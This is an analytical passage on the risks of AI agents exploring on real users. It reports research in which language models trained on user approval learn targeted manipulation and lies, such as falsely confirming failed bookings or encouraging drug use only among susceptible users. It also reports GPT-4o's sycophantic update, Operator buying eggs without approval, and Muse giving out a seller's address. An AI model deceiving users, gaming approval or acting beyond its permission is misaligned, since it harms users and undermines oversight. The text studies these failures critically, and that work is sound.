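An agent can also do less harm by learning more from each mistake. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, describe a robot assistant that steals candy and gets a mild penalty. The robot should conclude that other actions its owner considers similar are wrong too, without trying them. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

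The researchers collected 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions. People rated each action's morality from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers built learning agents that each used a different language model's similarity judgments. In each of 1,000 rounds, an agent used posterior sampling to choose one of ten randomly selected actions and received that action's morality rating, with some noise, as its reward. It practised on 25 actions, and the researchers tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

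Agents with more human-like similarity judgments earned higher rewards and chose fewer actions rated below 50, both while learning and in the test. The pattern also held for most of ten separate human values, including honesty and fairness. One exception was how difficult people found an action, for which more human-like judgments made no significant difference in the test. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty ratings depend more on each person's own abilities.

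In simulations with artificial ratings, agents whose similarity judgments were too far from the true ones did worse than ordinary posterior sampling, which learned about each action separately. Errors about how new actions resemble familiar ones mattered more than errors about how familiar actions resemble each other. For example, a photo assistant that grouped pictures by colour might respond to a complaint about deleting a beach portrait by protecting every picture of the sea, while still deleting portraits taken indoors.

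The study used average ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so it didn't test whether an agent could learn one unusual person's values. Better generalisation also doesn't limit harm, because an agent using posterior sampling still has to make its first mistake, and that mistake could be worse than stealing candy.

### What a limit needs in advance

A limit on exploration is only as good as what the designer knows before the agent starts:

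| Method | What it limits | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the first batch | Loss from each trial | An action that is really reversible, and an owner who reacts |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Chance of being unable to return | A safe home and realistic probabilities for how the world works |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Each action in each place | A safe place to start, and safety that changes smoothly |
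| Wu and colleagues | Total expected loss relative to a baseline | An acceptable baseline with a positive value, and a limit on noise |
| Deb and colleagues | Total score of the better item shown | The baseline's scores or bounds on them, and the largest possible difference in utility |
| Bahar and colleagues | Expected value for each person | A safe option, and correct starting probabilities for the others |
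| Dragazis and Pacchiano | Chance of excessive cost in each round | A dose of zero, the effect of each dose, and a limit on noise |

For a new owner, the assistant may have little of this. It can usually start safely by leaving the archive alone for a day. The worst possible loss is harder to know because it depends on the values the assistant is trying to learn.

A mistake about this margin can remove the protection. Suppose the assistant that serves many owners believed that a wrong deletion loses at most 20. Its budget would then allow a deletion after 42 owners instead of 337. If the deletion actually lost 200, the total value would fall to 56, below the required minimum of 236.

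## Exploration on real users

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated users or paid raters, who lost little when a system guessed wrongly. A system in everyday use learns from people who are affected by what it does. If it harms them, it may have been trying an experiment, or it may have been optimising a poor measure of what they want. The difference matters because exploring less does not correct a poor measure.

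### A car that tests other drivers

In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) programmed a self-driving car to find out whether a nearby driver is paying attention. On a motorway, the car edges towards the other driver's lane. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up to avoid it, while a distracted one may carry on as before. The car can also test a driver by braking in front of them or inching forward at a junction.

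The car gives each possible state of the driver a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reaction. It plans its moves to maximise

reduction in uncertainty + λ × ordinary driving reward,

where the driving reward includes avoiding collisions. Suppose the car starts with even odds, and a nudge makes attentive drivers slow down nine times in ten and distracted drivers twice in ten. The nudge then removes about 0.4 of the car's 1 bit of uncertainty on average. Staying in lane removes none if both kinds of driver behave alike. If a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 and λ is 1, the car will nudge as long as this adds less than a 1 in 2,500 chance of a collision. If λ is 10, the limit is 1 in 25,000. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment.

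The formula rewards the car equally for information it can use and information it can't, so a car that will never change lanes could still be rewarded for nudging. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the driver's state is not the real goal and that balancing identification against the task remains difficult.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried the system in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They sometimes watched the road and sometimes played a game on a phone. The probing car judged their attention more accurately than a car that only observed them. When the driver was distracted, the probing car moved back into its own lane, braked less or backed away from the junction.

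Any harm from this method would come from exploration, because the car would otherwise have kept its distance. The danger is greatest for distracted drivers, whom the car identifies by getting close enough to see that they don't react. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator. The researchers did not test whether people would accept such probing. They warn that it might make a defensive driver more aggressive, although their model assumes that the driver's state stays fixed.

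*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports benefits from a similar method in simulation, but still assumes that the human doesn't change. Feng's *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) examines newer vehicles that can also ask questions and explain their manoeuvres. These vehicles partly shape the behaviour they observe, so older findings about reading a driver's state may not fully apply.

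### Language models trained on user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model to earn a thumbs-up from the people it talks to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held conversations, received ratings and learned from the best and worst of them. The ratings were unreliable in a different way in each of four settings:

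| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Help with a booking, when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
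| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours emerged within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users susceptible, meaning those users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

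Training on user feedback can favour a model that gives harmful encouragement only to susceptible users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Ordinary users always give a thumbs-up to good advice and never to harmful encouragement, while susceptible users give a thumbs-up to good advice half the time and to harmful encouragement every time. Giving everyone good advice gets 990 thumbs-up, and encouraging everyone gets 20. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else good advice gets all 1,000. The developer sees approval rise by about 1% and has no obvious reason to worry.

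Williams and colleagues name imperfect feedback as the root cause of the harm. The training method explored only through the randomness in the model's writing. They expect that better exploration would make the manipulation more effective, since the model would more easily find tactics that score well. Exploring less might delay the problem, but a model that manipulates people would still get the highest score.

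Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the original training, even when every simulated user was susceptible. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores were the same as before training.

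The researchers found the same pattern when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No real users took part, partly because such an experiment might be unethical. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. The 2% result is therefore good evidence of what training can produce if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

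This kind of targeting is harder with paid raters because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its response. A personal assistant needs to know a lot about its user to serve them well, and it could use the same knowledge to tell who is easy to please with a lie. If the photo owner rated the assistant as soon as the archive looked tidy, a missing portrait wouldn't lower the score.

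### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A milder form of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

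OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, the company believes, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 1 and a flattering one at 0.7, while user ratings score them at 0.6 and 1. If ratings make up 10% of the total, honesty wins by 0.96 to 0.73. Once they exceed about 43%, training favours flattery. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

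OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update before release generally looked good, though none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

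OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people were harmed.

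The A/B test was an experiment on real users, and keeping it small was sensible. The wider harm came from optimising for approval and then judging the result by approval. A test is unlikely to expose a flaw in a measure it shares with the training. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI's account, the company collected ratings, trained a new version of the model, tested it and released it to everyone, rather than having the model update itself after each conversation. It made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. This cycle lets people inspect each change before release, but any mistake they miss reaches every user at once. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let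 volunteers try a model first.

### When a personal agent has to ask

A chatbot that misjudges its user gives bad advice, but an agent can act on the mistake directly by sending email or spending money. Companies have mostly dealt with this by requiring the user's approval before certain actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early web-browsing agent, describes how the agent asks users to confirm critical actions and refuses some high-risk tasks.

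These rules don't always hold. NZ Herald reported that Operator was supposed to get confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including making a purchase or sending an email. In February 2025, it bought a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist without permission, for $31 according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

Agents released since then follow similar rules but do more before asking for approval. OpenAI launched its "dots" in September 2026. Reynar (2026) notes in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that when a dot's owner isn't using it, it looks for ways to help by going through connected apps with read-only tools. One tester's dot found that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots request approval before sensitive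 actions.

In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with something like a fingerprint. She adds that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Meta's agent Muse also needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

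| Agent | What it can do by itself | What needs approval | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Browse the web | Significant or irreversible actions, such as purchases and emails | Some high-risk tasks |
| ChatGPT agent, its successor | Browse the web | Purchases, emails and other actions with real-world consequences | High-risk tasks such as bank transfers |
| Dots | Read connected apps and prepare work | Sensitive actions, and every purchase | |
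| Muse | Compare products, and answer Marketplace messages if the user has allowed it | Every purchase | |

In late September 2026, Matt Robb of Toronto was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, and Meta's AI agent Muse had permission to answer messages. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Muse negotiated a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing message setting had allowed this, but Robb expected Muse to get his approval before a visit. He was out when the buyer came, and the buyer left after about 20 minutes.

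Robb permitted a type of action, but his wishes depended on the message's content. A wrong reply about the keyboard's condition does little harm, but nobody can take back a home address once it has been sent. Rules that single out purchases and treat messages as routine will miss such cases.

OpenAI also limits who can use a new feature at first. Dots were initially available only to subscribers on an expensive plan. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was because dots needed a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help OpenAI and users learn how people use them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a cheaper plan gained access on 2 December. A gradual release is a form of exploration on users that limits how many people an early mistake can affect.

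### How often people refuse

The most detailed figures on approval come from coding agents, which run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent originally asked by default before running any command or changing a file, but people gradually stopped paying attention, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may be wrong more often than single commands.

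A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless. To check, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not why, and approving the dangerous command didn't run it. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may take more care with their own files than with a test project, but the decline suggests that frequent questions make each answer less reliable.

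The automated check alone would have blocked 937 commands. Testers stopped only six that it let through, so they added almost nothing.

Careless approvals are also poor evidence about what a person wants. Suppose the photo owner approves every deletion of clutter and, like the testers, 86.4% of the deletions they would regret. An approval then raises the probability that a photo is clutter only from 90% to about 91%. Asking this owner also prevents fewer mistakes, so the chance of error has to exceed 3.7% before asking is better than deleting without asking, compared with 0.5% for an attentive owner. The assistant would do better to hide the photos.

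Companies have responded by asking users for approval less often. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise subscriptions have by default used an automated check that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic said in October that it was extending the check to most of its Claude apps.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond what Codex may do by default and would once have interrupted the user. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so it had to stop and ask only three times. In tests on artificial cases of an agent overstepping, the reviewer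 caught 90.3%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which system to use and may have chosen differently for risky work.

Automated checks are good at recognising actions that almost anyone would regret, such as publishing a password. They are worse at judging what matters to a particular person. An automated reviewer can detect that a command permanently deletes 40 photographs, but not that one of them is the last picture of the owner's mother, unless something in the files or the conversation indicates it. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer takes the user's intent into account and will approve a nominally risky action that the user explicitly requested,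 but this works only as well as the request expresses what the user wants.

### Who bears the cost of learning

A photo owner who loses one batch and then has 49 others sorted correctly at least benefits from what the assistant learned. In many real cases, one person is harmed or put at risk and somebody else benefits. A self-driving car's nudge helps its passenger but puts the driver in the next lane at risk. Some people received bad advice from GPT-4o, and OpenAI used what it learned to improve its tests for later users. Robb's buyer, who had not chosen to use Muse, wasted a trip.

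In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised the ethical questions posed by systems that run experiments on users by themselves. Computer scientists had long run large experiments on users, but these autonomous systems were only emerging. They considered the questions urgent because such systems affect services that large populations depend on, such as transport. In an ordinary A/B test, a person designs the two versions and can ask whether either might hurt someone. A bandit algorithm chooses what to try on each user, perhaps thousands of times a day, and nobody reviews each choice.

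Medicine developed its rules for human experimentation after serious abuses. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* recounts that the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and that the Belmont Report of 1979 followed a study in which American health officials observed men with syphilis for four decades. It argues that social media and generative AI now subject people to constant experiments without comparable checks. It gives the example of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people have little choice of provider.

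Three of medicine's standards bear directly on exploration:

| Standard | Clinical trial | Ordinary product test | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Participants learn the risks, agree to take part and can leave | Users accept general terms and may not know a test is under way | OpenAI did not announce the update in advance |
| Genuine uncertainty | Experts don't know which treatment is better | The company usually hopes the new version is better | User ratings were positive, but some expert testers had doubts |
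| Stopping rule | Researchers set it in advance, often with an independent committee to apply it | The company decides as results arrive | OpenAI watched early use and acted after two days |

Genuine uncertainty is a hard condition for an exploring system to meet. In the photo example, the expected value is −11 for deleting the first batch and 6.1 for hiding it. Nobody who accepts those figures is uncertain about which is better for the owner, so a trial committee would reject posterior sampling, which deletes the batch nine times in ten. Taken strictly, the condition rules out any action that the system expects to be worse for the person and would take only to learn something. Bahar and colleagues' rule is similar, but it requires only that each person's expected value be at least that of the safe option, so it allows a gamble between a good option and a bad one.

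A rule that stops a test when average approval falls can miss harm to a few users. In the example with 20 susceptible users, average approval rose, so the rule would never have stopped the test. Reading individual conversations would work better. If 2% of them contain harmful encouragement, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer must still recognise the harm, and while praise for drug use is easy to spot, a reviewer could easily miss a model gently talking someone out of a flight.

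### The cost of not experimenting

A company that never tries anything new on its users also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Suppose a new feature has a one in ten chance of being worth 1 unit to each of a million future users. To find out, the company has to try it on 1,000 people, who each lose 5 units if it doesn't work. The expected benefit is 100,000 units and the expected loss is 4,500. If the company refuses to run the trial, it protects 1,000 identifiable people but deprives a much larger number of a possible benefit without their knowing.

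Some problems also appear only in real use. OpenAI says that its evaluations can't catch everything and that public use helps it notice subtle changes in a model's behaviour. Releasing an update to everyone without a trial exposes more people and leaves nobody on the old version for comparison, even if it isn't called an experiment. The existing arrangement can be harmful too. Anthropic's test of the approval prompts gave it more reason to doubt a safeguard that stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

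The argument is a strong reason to learn, but a weaker reason to learn from people who haven't agreed to take part. In the example, compensating all 1,000 participants for their expected loss would use less than 5% of the benefit, so the company could afford to recruit volunteers. Anthropic hired the participants in its study and made sure no dangerous command could run. OpenAI has promised to run trials with volunteers.

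People who volunteer to test a chatbot, however, may be more sceptical of it than those it would manipulate, so a trial could miss the 2% who are at risk. Deliberately including at-risk people would expose them to the harm the trial is meant to detect, which is one reason Williams and colleagues used simulated users.

Anyone who might be harmed also has to consent, and sometimes getting their consent is impossible. A self-driving car can't ask the driver in the next lane for permission to test their reactions, and an assistant that answers strangers' messages can't first enrol them in a study. These people's protection depends entirely on how much risk the designer allows the system to take.
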